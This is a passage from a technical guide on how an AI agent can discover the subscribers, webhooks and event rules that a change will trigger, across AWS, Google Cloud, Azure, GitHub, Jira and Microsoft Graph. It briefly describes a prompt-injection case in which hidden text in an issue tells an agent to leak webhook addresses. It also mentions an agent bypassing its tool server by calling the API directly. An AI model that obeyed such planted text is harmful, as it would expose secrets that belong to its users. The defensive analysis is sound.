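Either way the agent uses `DeleteObjects`, which accepts up to 1,000 objects at a time, so it makes 40 calls. S3 puts only one event in each notification, so batching doesn't reduce the number of notifications.

The bucket's notification configuration contains a Lambda function, an SNS topic and the EventBridge switch. The function, which updates a search index, subscribes to `s3:ObjectRemoved:DeleteMarkerCreated` with the prefix `archive/`. The topic subscribes to `s3:ObjectRemoved:Delete` with the same prefix. It has three confirmed, unfiltered subscriptions: a records manager's email address, a billing system and a partner company's server. The function and the topic can't subscribe to the same event for the same objects, because S3 rejects overlapping filters.

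The default bus has 14 rules. The agent sorts them as follows:

| Number of rules | What the agent finds | Does the deletion trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | They run on a schedule and have no pattern | No |
| 4 | They select events from other AWS services | No |
| 1 | It selects `Object Created` | Not directly |
| 1 | It selects `PutBucketPolicy` calls from CloudTrail | No |
| 1 | It selects deleted objects, but its state is `DISABLED` | No |
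| 2 | They select deleted objects and are enabled | Yes |

The agent tests the nine rules that have a pattern, and three match. One of those is disabled, so the agent excludes it. The other two have one target each: a compliance log and a function that closes the matching record in a customer database. No trail records calls on the bucket's objects, so CloudTrail adds nothing to the list of subscribers.

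Assume first that each object has a single version:

| Receiver | Deliveries if the agent adds delete markers | Deliveries if it deletes permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Search index function | 40,000 | 0 |
| Three SNS subscriptions | 0 | 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 |
| Targets of the two rules | 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 | 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 |
| **Total** | **120,000** | **200,000** |

The type of deletion changes both who gets notified and how many notifications are sent. Delete markers cause the search index to drop the invoices, but the records manager gets no email. Permanent deletion leaves 40,000 entries in the search index for files that no longer exist, and SNS emails the records manager once for each file.

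EventBridge notifies the same two targets in both cases. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge mapping and troubleshooting* shows that EventBridge reports both kinds of removal as `Object Deleted` events. The event's `deletion-type` field is either `Delete Marker Created` or `Permanently Deleted`, but a rule or its target has to check it. If the customer database function doesn't, it will close 40,000 records for files that S3 has only hidden. Removing the delete markers later would restore the files but not reopen the records.

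For a permanent deletion, the number of versions matters more than the number of objects. If each object has three versions and the agent deletes every version, it makes 120,000 deletions with five deliveries each, or 600,000 deliveries in total. The agent should count the versions first with `ListObjectVersions`.

A third option is a lifecycle rule, a setting that makes S3 delete objects after a certain time. The function and the topic would receive nothing, because neither `ObjectRemoved` event covers these automatic deletions, which have separate `s3:LifecycleExpiration` events. But EventBridge would get an `Object Deleted` event with `Lifecycle Expiration` as the reason, so the compliance log and the customer database would still react unless their rules exclude it.

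The totals are minimums because S3 may occasionally send the same notification twice. Notifications can also arrive out of order. AWS's *Amazon S3 Event Notifications* states that they usually arrive within seconds but can take a minute or longer. EventBridge retries failed deliveries for up to 24 hours by default, so a target that is down during the deletion may react the next day.

Subscribers can also trigger each other. If the search index function writes a small log file to the same bucket each time it runs, S3 sends another 40,000 events to EventBridge, and the rule for `Object Created` now matches. AWS warns of a worse case, in which a function writes to the bucket that triggers it and keeps triggering itself. The agent can't see this in any of the lists, so it would have to read the function's code.

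### Google Cloud and Azure

**Google Cloud Storage** also stores notification configurations on the bucket. An agent with the permission `storage.buckets.get` can list them with `gcloud storage buckets notifications list`. Each configuration sends events to a Pub/Sub topic, so the agent needs a second query to list the topic's subscriptions, whereas an S3 configuration can show a Lambda function directly. In a versioned bucket, an ordinary deletion triggers `OBJECT_ARCHIVE` and a permanent one triggers `OBJECT_DELETE`, so an agent that checks only for `OBJECT_DELETE` would miss subscribers to ordinary deletions.

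Google's counterpart to EventBridge is Eventarc, where subscriptions are called triggers. `gcloud eventarc triggers list`, which needs the `eventarc.triggers.list` permission, returns each trigger's filters and destination. A trigger for storage events has the bucket's name in a separate field, so the agent can search for the bucket without testing sample events, which is more convenient than EventBridge. Triggers can also react to Google's audit logs, which record API calls much as CloudTrail does. The bucket's own notification list doesn't show those triggers, so, as on S3, an empty list doesn't prove that the bucket has no subscribers.

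Unlike EventBridge, **Azure Event Grid** can search for subscriptions by source resource, so an agent can get with one command what can take dozens of calls on AWS. Running `az eventgrid event-subscription list` with a storage account's identifier as `--source-resource-id` returns the account's subscriptions with their destinations, event types and filters. The agent needs the `Microsoft.EventGrid/eventSubscriptions/read` permission.

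Azure's list covers a whole storage account, which can hold many containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets. The agent therefore has to compare each subscription's subject filter with the path of the files it plans to change. For webhooks, the reply includes only the base of the URL, and reading the full URL requires another permission.

The agent has to search for some Azure subscribers separately. Subscriptions to configuration changes can belong to a resource group (a set of resources that a team manages together) or to the customer's whole Azure subscription (here, a billing unit), so the agent has to query both levels. Azure Functions, Microsoft's equivalent of Lambda, can also poll a container for changes, so the agent has to check the functions' settings too.

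## What the agent's credentials can see

An agent that can change a resource usually can't list the resource's subscribers. Most platforms keep separate permissions for a resource's contents and its settings, and they count subscriptions as settings. Three common changes show the gap:

| Change | Permission to make it | Permission to list the subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a pull request on GitHub | Write access to "Contents" | Read access to "Webhooks" |
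| Delete an object from an S3 bucket | `s3:DeleteObject` | `s3:GetBucketNotification` |
| Edit an issue in Jira | Permission to edit issues in that project | Administrator rights for the whole Jira site |

A policy labeled "read" may not let an agent list a resource's subscribers. In a sample policy for agents, AWS allows `s3:GetObject` and `s3:ListBucket` under the name `AllowS3ReadOperations`. An agent with only these permissions can download every file in a bucket but can't find out who gets notified when one is deleted. The gap between the access an agent needs for its task and the access it needs to list subscribers is widest in Jira, where an agent that corrects typos in one project would need control of the whole site to read its webhooks.

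The separation makes sense for people, because many employees edit files but few should decide where the company's data goes. It works less well for an agent that has to check for subscribers before it changes a resource.

### Five possible results

An agent that asks for a list of subscribers can get five results. Only the second is evidence that there are no subscribers, and it covers only the place the agent searched.

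| Result | Example | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A list | GitHub returns two webhooks | These two exist, and there may be others |
| An empty list that means none | S3 returns an empty notification configuration | The bucket's settings contain no subscriptions |
| An empty list that means none of yours | Shopify returns no subscriptions to an agent's app | The agent's app created none through the API |
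| A refusal | GitHub returns a 404 error for a repository's webhooks | Nothing about subscribers |
| No such call | Google Drive has no method for listing channels | Nothing about subscribers |

An empty list can mean that no subscriptions exist or that the agent's credentials can't see them, so the agent has to find out whose subscriptions the call covers, which the platform's documentation usually explains. For example, AWS documents that S3 returns an empty element if notifications are not enabled on the bucket, regardless of who makes the call.

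A supervisor can also test whether the call returns a subscription that is known to exist. Someone other than the agent has to have created that subscription, because otherwise a call that returns only the agent's own subscriptions would pass. If a shop's accounting app has a subscription and the agent's list is empty, the list leaves out other apps' subscriptions. If the subscription does appear, the call covers at least some other apps, though perhaps not all. On a GitHub organization, for example, the list could include a webhook that a person registered but omit those created by OAuth apps.

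**Refusals.** A 403 error normally means that the caller lacks permission, and a 404 normally means that the resource doesn't exist. But GitHub also returns 404 for private resources when a request isn't properly authenticated, to avoid confirming that they exist, according to its *Troubleshooting the REST API*. GitHub documents only two status codes, 200 and 404, for the call that lists a repository's webhooks. An agent could easily misread a 404 as "no webhooks found", but GitHub would return 200 and an empty list for a repository without webhooks.

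To find the cause of a 404, the agent can request the repository itself with the same token:

- If that also returns 404, the name is wrong or the token can't see the repository.
- If GitHub returns the repository, the token can see it but probably can't read its webhooks.

An agent using a classic token or an OAuth app can compare two headers in GitHub's reply. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `X-OAuth-Scopes` lists the scopes the token has, and `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes` lists those the call checks for. If the two lists share no scope, the token probably lacks one that the call needs. A shared scope doesn't prove that the token has enough access, because a scope can't give a token rights that its user lacks.

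On S3, a 403 can mean that the agent lacks `s3:GetBucketNotification` or named the wrong account as the bucket's expected owner. The agent can repeat the call without the expected owner. If that succeeds, another account owns the bucket, and the agent should check that it has the right bucket before using the reply.

An agent that reaches AWS through Amazon's own tool server may also be blocked by rules that deny requests because they came through that server. AWS advises customers to check for these rules. A supervisor can test for one by making the same call directly with the same credentials. If the call succeeds, the credentials are fine and a rule is blocking the agent.

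The platform may have no call for listing subscribers. An agent that guesses the path of a nonexistent call will often get a 404 too. It can't tell from the error that the call doesn't exist, so it has to check the platform's API reference. If the call isn't there, a stronger token won't help, and the agent should ask people instead.

### Empty pages in Microsoft Graph

A list can also look empty because the agent stopped reading too early. Microsoft Graph returns long lists in pages, each with a link to the next. In 2022, several developers found that their subscriptions came after dozens of empty pages.

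Prioste (2022) reported in *Graph Api Subscription List Empty* on June 13 that the call for listing subscriptions always returned an empty reply. Requesting a single subscription by its ID worked, so the subscriptions existed. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff reproduced the problem the same day and reported it as a bug. Two days later, another developer wrote that the subscriptions eventually appeared, sometimes after around 30 empty pages.

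Following the links didn't work for everyone. In the same thread, Rin (2022) reported following more than 50 links and finding only old subscriptions. The moderator reported getting normal results on June 24, less than three hours after that post. In an undated post in *Graph API Subscription list endpoint returns empty result*, Gazder described getting about 50 empty pages before the subscriptions. Gazder's applications made so many requests that Microsoft began to reject them with 429 ("too many requests") errors.

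The dated reports of these long runs of empty pages are all from 2022, and Microsoft may have fixed the cause. But Microsoft's current paging guide still allows empty pages and requires callers to continue until a reply has no `@odata.nextLink`, the field that holds the link to the next page. The agent can't shorten the process by asking for larger pages, because Microsoft's *List subscriptions* rules out the query parameters that normally set page size.

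An agent should follow every next-page link, and slow down if it gets a 429 error. It also needs a limit, such as 200 pages, in case the links never end. If it reaches the limit, or gives up after repeated errors, it should record the list as incomplete. As an extra check, it can request a known subscription by its ID. If Microsoft returns that subscription but the finished list doesn't contain it, the list is incomplete.

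If more of the quota is used than the listed subscriptions explain, that is weaker evidence of subscriptions the agent's credentials can't see, because the count may be wrong. Derek (2026), in *Ghost subscription blocks /teams/getAllMessages quota*, couldn't create a subscription to a company's Teams channel messages because the limit had been reached, yet the list of subscriptions was empty. Derek suspected that Microsoft's counter hadn't gone down when an old subscription ended. David Broggy, who answered the post but isn't identified as Microsoft staff, agreed and called this a known issue.

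It's also possible that another app used up the limit without appearing in Derek's list. The limit in the error message applied to "the user or the tenant", and Derek didn't mention having `Subscription.Read.All`, the permission for seeing other apps' subscriptions. An agent in this situation should ask an administrator which other apps read channel messages.

### Permission without a tool

Many agents access a platform's API through a tool server, a program that offers them a fixed set of actions, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the server has no tool for listing subscribers, the agent can't list them through that server, even if its token permits it.

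Version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server, which GitHub released in June and has since updated (GitHub, 2026), has tools for merging pull requests and deleting files but none for listing webhooks. It has `list_notifications` and `manage_repository_notification_subscription`, but these concern the user's own GitHub inbox. An agent that searches the tool names for "subscription" could easily pick the second by mistake.

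GitHub suggests the `repo` scope for tokens used with this server. That scope covers repository webhooks, so an agent may well have permission to read them but no tool for doing so. If the agent can run commands, it could call the API directly with the same token, though a supervisor may not want it to bypass its tools.

A tool can also be missing from an agent's list because of how the server was set up. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server hides tools when a classic token lacks the scopes they need. With a fine-grained token, the server shows all tools, and the API rejects calls the token doesn't allow. The server also leaves out some groups of tools unless someone turns them on. To check what the installed version can do, a supervisor can run `github-mcp-server tool-search "webhook"`, which searches tool names, descriptions and parameters.

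Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated on November 2, 2026, includes tools for editing and deleting Jira issues and merging Bitbucket pull requests, but none for listing webhooks in either product. The tools for deleting issues are off until an administrator enables them.

The `getJiraWorkflows` tool, which is off by default, might help find webhooks that administrators attach to a transition between two statuses. It returns every transition and the rules that restrict it. Atlassian's description doesn't mention the actions that follow a transition, so a supervisor should test the tool on a workflow known to call a webhook before relying on it.

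Atlassian's server initially shows an agent only its main tools, and the agent has to search for the rest with a tool called `discover`. A tool missing from the initial list may therefore still be available. Adding `tools=all` to the server's address returns the complete list.

According to AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, the `call_aws` tool in Amazon's server supports most of the more than 15,000 AWS API calls. These should include the S3, SNS and EventBridge listing calls, so the agent's credentials are likely to limit what it can list.

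Another tool, `run_script`, runs a short Python program that can make many calls and combine the results, so an agent can do the long EventBridge search in one step. An example setup from AWS sets the Region to `us-west-2` (Oregon), so an agent that copies it has to change this setting for buckets in other Regions.

For GitHub and Atlassian, a company can fill the gap with its own small tool that makes one listing call and returns the result, omitting whatever the company chooses.

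### Reasons to grant or withhold read access

The main argument for letting an agent read the list of subscribers is that it can already trigger them. Without the list, it can still do so, but it must either act without knowing what will happen or interrupt somebody each time to ask.

The main argument against letting the agent list webhook subscribers is that a webhook's address can itself be a secret. Some chat services and automation tools accept messages without a password from anyone who knows the address, which contains a long random string. Someone who obtained such an address could post fake alerts in a team's channel or start an automated process.

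GitHub replaces the webhook's signing secret with asterisks but returns the address in full. Microsoft also returns the full address, while Stripe, GitLab and Azure can hide all or part of it. A receiver that checks signatures is better protected if its address is exposed, but the list doesn't show whether it checks them.

Agents add more ways for webhook addresses to leak. An address that an agent reads may end up in its logs or in a comment it writes on a pull request. An attacker could also hide instructions in an issue that tell any agent reading it to copy the repository's webhook addresses into a reply.

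Read access may reveal more than the subscriptions. On GitHub, a fine-grained token with read access to "Webhooks" can retrieve past deliveries, including the data GitHub sent and the receiver's reply. GitHub's sample delivery contains the text of an issue, so a token without access to issues might still be able to read some of them this way.

Older scopes often combine reading with other powers. The classic `repo` scope gives full access to code and webhooks, and also covers collaborators and deployment statuses. GitHub's *New scopes for managing repository hooks* (2014) introduced narrower scopes that let outside services manage webhooks without seeing a repository's code. Even the narrowest, `read:repo_hook`, allows "ping" requests, which make GitHub send a test message to a webhook. Most receivers ignore these messages, but a badly written one might start work whenever it receives any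 message.

Much of this risk disappears if the agent never sees full addresses. A company's own listing tool could return only the server's name, the event types and whether the subscription is active, which is usually enough to recognize a deployment server or a chat service. To distinguish two subscribers on the same server, the tool can add a short code calculated from the full address. The code would be the same each time but wouldn't reveal the random part of the address.

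The argument for granting an agent read access seems stronger on platforms that offer a narrow read permission, as GitHub and S3 do, especially if the addresses are shortened. If reading the list requires administrator powers, as in Jira, the risk of giving them to an agent is likely to outweigh the benefit, and a person or another system should read the list for the agent.

### Four ways to get the list

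A company can give the agent a token with broader permissions, set up a separate read-only identity, keep an inventory that a program refreshes on a schedule, or have an administrator run the query.

| Arrangement | How current the list is | Who holds the wider access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider token | Current | The agent making the change | Any leak or mistake affects both reading and changing |
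| Separate read-only identity | Current | A second credential | May see less where platforms list only the caller's own subscriptions |
| Scheduled inventory | As old as the last refresh | The program that builds it | Misses recent subscriptions |
| Administrator's query | Current when the administrator runs it | A person | Slow, and depends on the person running it correctly |

**A wider token** is the simplest choice when the agent lacks one small permission. For example, with read access to "Webhooks", an agent that merges pull requests can check the repository's webhooks before each merge. Widening the token makes less sense when an agent with a classic token needs to list a GitHub organization's webhooks, because the scope required to list them also lets the agent delete them.

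**A separate read-only identity** lets an agent list subscribers without using a credential that can change the resource. On AWS, a company can set up several credential profiles, and the agent can choose one for each request with the `aws_profile` parameter. It could list a bucket's subscribers with one profile and delete objects with another. This limits what each credential can do, but the agent still sees everything both return. To keep subscribers' addresses from the agent that makes changes, the company needs a second agent or program to do the listing.

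AWS also lets a company limit all requests through the AWS tool server to read-only actions, while the same user can still make changes directly. The company does this with the condition `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which identifies those requests. AWS warns that rules based on the old `aws-mcp` actions no longer have any effect, so companies that wrote earlier rules to block agents should check them.

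Giving the agent a separate identity can reduce what it sees on Shopify and in Jira's list of dynamic webhooks, because a new app has no subscriptions of its own to list. Microsoft Graph has the same problem unless the new app has `Subscription.Read.All` and the right person signs in.

A scheduled inventory suits companies with many agents. A program with wide read access collects subscriptions from every platform, shortens the addresses and saves the result where agents can read it. It pages through Graph's results once per refresh instead of once per change, which reduces the risk of 429 errors.

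The drawback is that the inventory is always slightly out of date. Suppose a company adds ten subscriptions every 30 days, at random times, and refreshes the inventory once a day. When an agent reads it, the inventory is 12 hours old on average, so the expected number of missing subscriptions is 10 / 30 × 0.5 = 0.17, and the chance that at least one is missing is about 15%. With an hourly refresh, that chance falls to about 0.7%. Most of the missing subscriptions would be unrelated to the agent's change, so the chance of missing a relevant one is lower.

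A daily refresh can miss short-lived subscriptions, such as a Graph subscription to somebody's presence, which can start and end between two refreshes. The program also faces the same restrictions as any other caller, so to get a full list from Graph, somebody has to keep a Global Administrator's sign-in valid and secure. Because an expired sign-in could leave an old list in place that still looks complete, the inventory should record when each source was last read successfully.

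Having an administrator list the subscribers is often the only option for Jira's site-wide webhooks or GitHub's enterprise webhooks. This keeps powerful credentials away from agents, and the administrator may recognize an address that the agent wouldn't. But people are slow to answer, and an administrator who gets the same request ten times a day will probably start approving changes without checking them.

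The agent can make the administrator's job easier by writing out the exact request. For a Jira change, it could name the call, the events it expects and the project it will edit. It could then ask the administrator to return only the matching webhooks, with shortened addresses. It should also ask for webhooks with an empty query, because a search for the project's name would miss them.

An agent could combine these arrangements. For everyday changes, it could use the inventory and repeat the narrow calls its own token allows just before making each change. For a rare change that is hard to undo, such as deleting a Jira project, it makes sense to wait for an administrator to run a new query.

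## Subscribers that no list shows

An agent can miss subscribers even when it has every permission it needs. An event may pass into another cloud account, an outside company's servers or an automation service, where the agent has no credentials. Some systems also react to changes without subscribing to anything. The agent can often see where an event leaves its view, and records of earlier changes sometimes show that its list is missing a subscriber.

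### One deletion, two AWS accounts

An EventBridge rule can send events to a bus in another AWS account. Suppose the company that owns the bucket `acme-records` keeps its compliance log in a second account, and the rule for deleted invoices sends events to a bus there. When the agent lists the rule's targets, it gets the bus's ARN:

```
arn:aws:events:eu-central-1:444455556666:event-bus/central-records
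```

The agent can see the second account's number there, but it needs credentials in that account or its owner's permission to read the rules on that bus. Without that access, the agent can't tell whether the bus has one rule that writes to the log or thirty that do other things.

A deleted invoice gets from the bucket to the log in five steps:

| Step | Permission or setting behind it | Visible from the first account? |
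|---|---|---|
| S3 sends an `Object Deleted` event to the first account's default bus | The EventBridge switch on the bucket | Yes |
| The rule matches, and EventBridge assumes the target's role | The role's policy allows `events:PutEvents` on the second account's bus | Yes |
| The event arrives on the second account's bus | That bus's policy allows `events:PutEvents` from the first account | Only whether the delivery failed |
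| Rules on the second bus match | The second account's own settings | No |
| Their targets act | The second account's own settings | No |

AWS's *How do I configure EventBridge to send events* contains sample policies for both accounts. The second account can also grant the permission to a whole organization or to all AWS accounts, so its policy may not mention the first account.

According to AWS's *EventBridge event message structure*, the deletion event includes the object's key, the account that made the request and, for an API call, the source IP address. Rules in the second account can filter on any of these fields.

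The second account's owner may not know everything the event will trigger either. AWS warns that a rule without an `account` field in its pattern also matches events from other accounts. If a finance team wrote a rule on the receiving bus for deletions in its own buckets but left out that field, the agent's deletion in the first account could trigger the rule too.

If a rule in the second account forwards the event to a third account, EventBridge doesn't deliver it there. The agent's supervisor therefore needs to ask only the second account's owner about forwarding rules. But a function in the second account could still react to the event by sending a new one.

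An EventBridge rule can also send events directly to a queue or function in another account, without a second event bus. AWS introduced this option in *Amazon EventBridge announces direct delivery to cross-account targets* (2025). The launch post by Aleksandrov and Vladimirov, *Introducing cross-account targets for Amazon EventBridge Event Buses*, described it as covering all supported targets, but AWS's current guide lists only API Gateway, Kinesis Data Streams, Lambda, SNS and SQS. The sending account needs a role with permission to use the target, and the receiving account has to attach a policy to the target that grants the sender access.

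With direct delivery, the receiving team doesn't need any EventBridge resources. If the supervisor asks that team for its EventBridge rules, the team may truthfully answer that it has none, even though a program is collecting every event from the team's queue. It is better to send the team the target's ARN and ask what reads from it.

Companies also share one central bus among many accounts. Liedig, in *Simplifying cross-account access with Amazon EventBridge resource policies*, shows how the bus's owner can let an outside account create rules on the bus. The owner can use the `events:creatorAccount` condition to restrict that account to reading the details and targets of rules it created. An agent in that account then couldn't inspect other accounts' rules, so the bus's owner has to inspect them.

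### Vendors and their other systems

When a customer installs an app, the app's maker receives events on its own servers and can forward them. The project planner from the GitHub example might send each closed issue to an email provider and to the workspace of a contractor who shares the project. The contractor is another tenant of the planner, so the customer's administrator can't look up what the contractor has connected to that workspace.

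The customer can't confirm the first delivery either. According to GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*, only an app's owner and any managers the owner has appointed can see the app's delivery records.

When a vendor sends events to a customer's EventBridge bus, CloudTrail can record the delivery, but AWS gives that record only to the vendor and omits the ARN of the customer's bus. The vendor can confirm that it sent an event, but only the customer can look up which rules received it.

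The customer therefore has to ask the vendor where an event goes. Many vendors publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data for them. The list can help the customer ask better questions, but a company on it may only store data, and another customer's workspace won't appear on it.

### Relays such as Zapier and n8n

A relay is a service that receives an event and forwards it to other systems. If a webhook's address belongs to Zapier, the agent can determine from it which service to ask about, but not what the workflow there does. Companies can run n8n on their own servers, so an n8n address may include only the company's own domain.

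Public n8n workflows give some idea of what can be behind such an address. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyzed 6,003 workflow templates that use a large language model. The templates contain 104,743 nodes, about 17 each, not counting notes and other parts that do nothing. A node is one step or component, such as a condition, a database query, a Slack message or a model's settings.

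Only 23.27% of the workflows were straight chains. Others had branches that split and merge (22.32%), loops (18.92%) or several unconnected parts (18.74%). One event can therefore have different results depending on its contents.

The researchers also followed the paths from each language model to see whether its output could reach an outside service:

| What the researchers found after the model | Workflows | Share |
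|---|---|---|
| An outside action, with conditions or checks on the way | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| An outside action, with no detected checks | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| An outside action that needs a person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the templates, the model's output could reach an outside service without a detected approval step. Even the 2.78% may overstate human control, because a workflow needed only one path with an approval to be counted in that group. But the search required explicit signs of approval, so it may have missed informal ones. It also stopped after six steps, so it may have missed some outside actions further along.

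These figures don't give the odds for a particular n8n address. The sample contains only public templates that use a language model, many of them probably written as examples. The researchers studied how the templates were designed, not what happened when people ran them, and private workflows may be simpler or more careful. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a relay is the final recipient.

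When a relay contains a language model, its reaction also depends on wording. One workflow in the study starts when somebody uploads an invoice to Slack. It converts the image to text, has a model extract the amounts, compares them with a database, and updates or archives the entry. It asks a person only in ambiguous cases. If an agent uploads a cleaner scan of an old invoice, the model might read the total differently and the workflow might update the wrong entry.

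Whoever runs the relay can usually find out quickly which services it sends events to. n8n, for example, exports a workflow as a JSON file with its steps, settings and connections, so an agent can follow the path from the trigger to each outside service. The file doesn't include the state of those services or the model's future answers.

### Polling and log readers

Some programs poll even when they also have a webhook. Argo CD, which deploys software from Git repositories, checks them every three minutes, and a webhook only removes the delay, according to its *Git Webhook Configuration*. Switching off the webhook therefore wouldn't stop Argo CD from finding the agent's merge.

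Relays also poll. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n template that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, uses a model to sort the new messages, and saves draft replies. The polling interval is in the workflow's JSON file, and the inbox has no record of a subscription.

Other programs read logs. Splunk, whose software collects and searches logs, offers an add-on that fetches GitHub's audit log using a personal access token rather than a webhook. A company could set an alert on the collected entries so that a change to a repository's settings opens a ticket for the security team.

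On AWS, a CloudTrail trail saves records as files in an S3 bucket, where other programs can read them. That log bucket can have its own subscribers, which S3 can notify when a new log file is added. An agent that checks only the bucket it is changing won't find these subscribers, so it should also check the notification configuration of any bucket that stores logs about the bucket it is changing.

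A subscriber that reads events from a log may also receive different information from one that subscribes directly. A reply in *Missing EventBridge events from S3*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, confirms that CloudTrail logs a bulk deletion as one event and omits the objects' keys (their names). S3's server access logs, which record requests to a bucket, do include the keys. If an agent deletes 40,000 objects in 40 calls, a subscriber that relies on CloudTrail gets about 40 events without the keys, while a direct subscriber gets 40,000 events.

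Polling can leave traces if the company keeps the right logs. GitHub's audit log can contain `git.fetch` and `git.clone` entries, according to an edition of GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* for self-hosted servers. A tool that fetches a repository every three minutes would produce 480 entries a day, in a regular pattern that is easy to recognize. GitHub keeps Git events for only seven days, according to its *What are audit logs?*, so a monthly job may not show up. A program that gets the latest commit through the REST API wouldn't show up either, because it doesn't perform a Git fetch.

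S3 server access logs can show an unfamiliar account listing a bucket at regular intervals. This is evidence that somebody is watching the bucket, but not that they act on what they find, since a backup program and a billing program can make identical requests.

### Delivery logs and audit logs

GitHub.com keeps a webhook's delivery log for three days and Enterprise Server keeps it for seven, according to GitHub's documentation. If somebody merged a similar pull request yesterday, the agent can check the logs to see which events each listed webhook received. It can't use them to find a hidden webhook, because GitHub stores each log under the webhook it belongs to.

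A delivery log can omit events that were sent. On July 14, 2026, a faulty rollout stopped GitHub from saving about 2.4 million delivery records over 20 minutes. GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) reports that 95% of those deliveries had reached their receivers. An agent that checked the log afterwards could have concluded that a deployment server never received the event for a merge it had already deployed.

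Audit logs are more useful for finding subscribers that the lists omit. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* explains that `hook.create` records an added webhook and `integration_installation.create` records an installed app. Other entries show when someone changed a webhook's events or deleted the webhook. The log covers 180 days but displays only the last three months by default, so the supervisor has to enter an earlier start date to see older entries.

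Comparing the audit log with the webhook list may reveal the time tracker in the GitHub example, whose webhook not even an organization owner can list. If the tracker registered its webhook four months ago, the owner should find a `hook.create` entry with no matching webhook in the list and no later `hook.destroy` entry. An entry from a year ago would no longer be in the log. GitHub doesn't state whether it logs webhooks from OAuth apps the same way, so an owner could test this first by connecting a harmless app.

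### CloudTrail records and policies that name outside accounts

CloudTrail keeps a free history of management events for the past 90 days in each Region. For EventBridge, this includes every call that creates or changes a rule, so a supervisor can see who made a new rule, when, and with what pattern. The history is a good supplement to an old inventory because it shows what people have added since.

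CloudTrail is much weaker evidence of where events went. In May, AWS added an option to log `PutEvents` calls, which place events on a bus (AWS, 2026). Customers have to turn it on, and CloudTrail gives the record only to the account that made the call, not to the owner of the receiving bus. If a rule forwards an event to another bus in the same Region, EventBridge adds no second record.

In the invoice example, S3 creates the event itself and both buses are in Frankfurt, so neither account should have a CloudTrail record of the event passing from one bus to the other. If the second bus were in Ireland, the first account could have a record, because EventBridge uses that account's role to make the call. The record would be in Ireland, and would exist only if the first account had turned on this kind of logging there.

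Permissions can reveal a path that logs don't. A supervisor can search the first account's roles for those that EventBridge may assume, then check their permissions for ARNs with unfamiliar account numbers. A bucket policy that lets an outside account read objects shows that the account could be polling the bucket. A bus's policy shows who may send events to it and who may add rules. In every case the policy proves only that somebody allowed the access, and the rule that used it may since have been deleted.

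The bill is a smaller clue. When an account sends events to another account, AWS charges the sender for them as custom events. If an account has these charges but none of its own programs create custom events, a rule is probably sending events to another account.

Policies can also rule out some recipients. AWS provides a sample organization policy that blocks an account from using any resource outside its organization. If a company applies it, EventBridge can't use the account's roles to deliver events to a queue or bus outside the organization.

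However, the organization's limits may not apply to bus targets created before March 2, 2023, because these can lack a role, which AWS recommends adding. The policy also probably won't stop an SNS topic from sending messages to a partner's web server, since the server isn't an AWS resource.

### Counting deliveries

EventBridge reports how many rules matched (`TriggeredRules`) and how many times it invoked a target (`Invocations`), both for each rule and for the whole account (AWS, *Monitoring Amazon EventBridge*). If an earlier change caused more deliveries than the listed subscriptions explain, a subscriber may be missing from the list.

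Suppose a colleague deleted 100 old invoices within five minutes last Tuesday. The agent's list has two enabled rules that match these deletions, each with one target, so the agent expects the deletions to have caused 100 × 2 = 200 invocations. The account's normal traffic produces about 60 invocations in five minutes.

| Metric for the whole account | Normal five minutes | During the deletion | Increase | Expected increase |
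|---|---|---|---|---|
| `TriggeredRules` | 60 | 360 | 300 | 200 |
| `Invocations` | 60 | 360 | 300 | 200 |

The deletion caused 300 − 200 = 100 unexplained invocations, one for each invoice. Because `TriggeredRules` is also 100 too high, the most likely explanation is a third rule with one target. If `TriggeredRules` had increased by only 200, a second target on one of the listed rules would be more likely. The supervisor can check each rule's metrics to find the one with about 100 extra invocations.

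That rule could be the account's rule for `Object Created` events, triggered by log files that the search index function writes after each deletion, rather than a hidden subscriber to deletions. This still matters because the agent's own deletion would trigger the same sequence of events.

A rule that matches both S3's own events and CloudTrail's records could also raise the count. This could explain the difference here if the 100 objects were deleted in separate calls, but not if they were deleted in one bulk call, which adds only one CloudTrail event. To rule out a coincidence in normal traffic, the supervisor can compare a second deletion of a different size. If deleting 250 objects led to about 250 unexplained invocations, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

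`InvocationAttempts` includes retries, and AWS's *Best practices for monitoring event delivery in Amazon EventBridge* gives a default of up to 185 retries. A single broken target could therefore cause 186 attempts for one event, which could be mistaken for many subscribers. `Invocations` excludes retries until a delivery fails permanently.

An expected count doesn't prove that the list is complete. AWS delivers these metrics on a best-effort basis, so some data may be missing. EventBridge also counts a delivery to the bus in the second account as one invocation, however many rules that bus has. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot issues with cross-account or cross-Region Amazon EventBridge rules?* therefore recommends checking the destination account's metrics to see whether a rule there matched.

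Event bus logs are easier to interpret because they record individual matches and deliveries. AWS introduced them in July 2025 (*Amazon EventBridge now supports enhanced logging for improved observability*, 2025). They are off by default, so somebody has to turn them on before the change the agent wants to study. The `INFO` level is enough to show matched rules and successful deliveries, while `ERROR` shows only problems.

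According to AWS's *Configuring logs for Amazon EventBridge event buses*, these logs omit events that match only managed rules, which AWS services create for the customer. An agent should therefore look for managed rules in the ordinary list of rules.

### What a test event can show

A supervisor can also send a test event and see who receives it. In the sample project by Aleksandrov and Vladimirov, the user publishes an event with the source `test`, then signs in to the target account to look for it in the queue and the function's log. The sender's metrics could show that delivery succeeded, but only someone with access to the target account can see what arrived.

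Such an event wouldn't match a rule for S3 deletions, which requires the source `aws.s3`. Customers can't send events under that name, so the supervisor would have to upload a dummy file to the bucket and delete it. The file's key needs the same prefix as the real invoices, or a filter could exclude it.

Suppose the function that closes customer records receives the event for `archive/2019/test.pdf`. It searches the database for a record with that file name, finds none and ends normally. When the agent deletes a real invoice, the same function finds the record and closes it. EventBridge reports a successful invocation in both cases.

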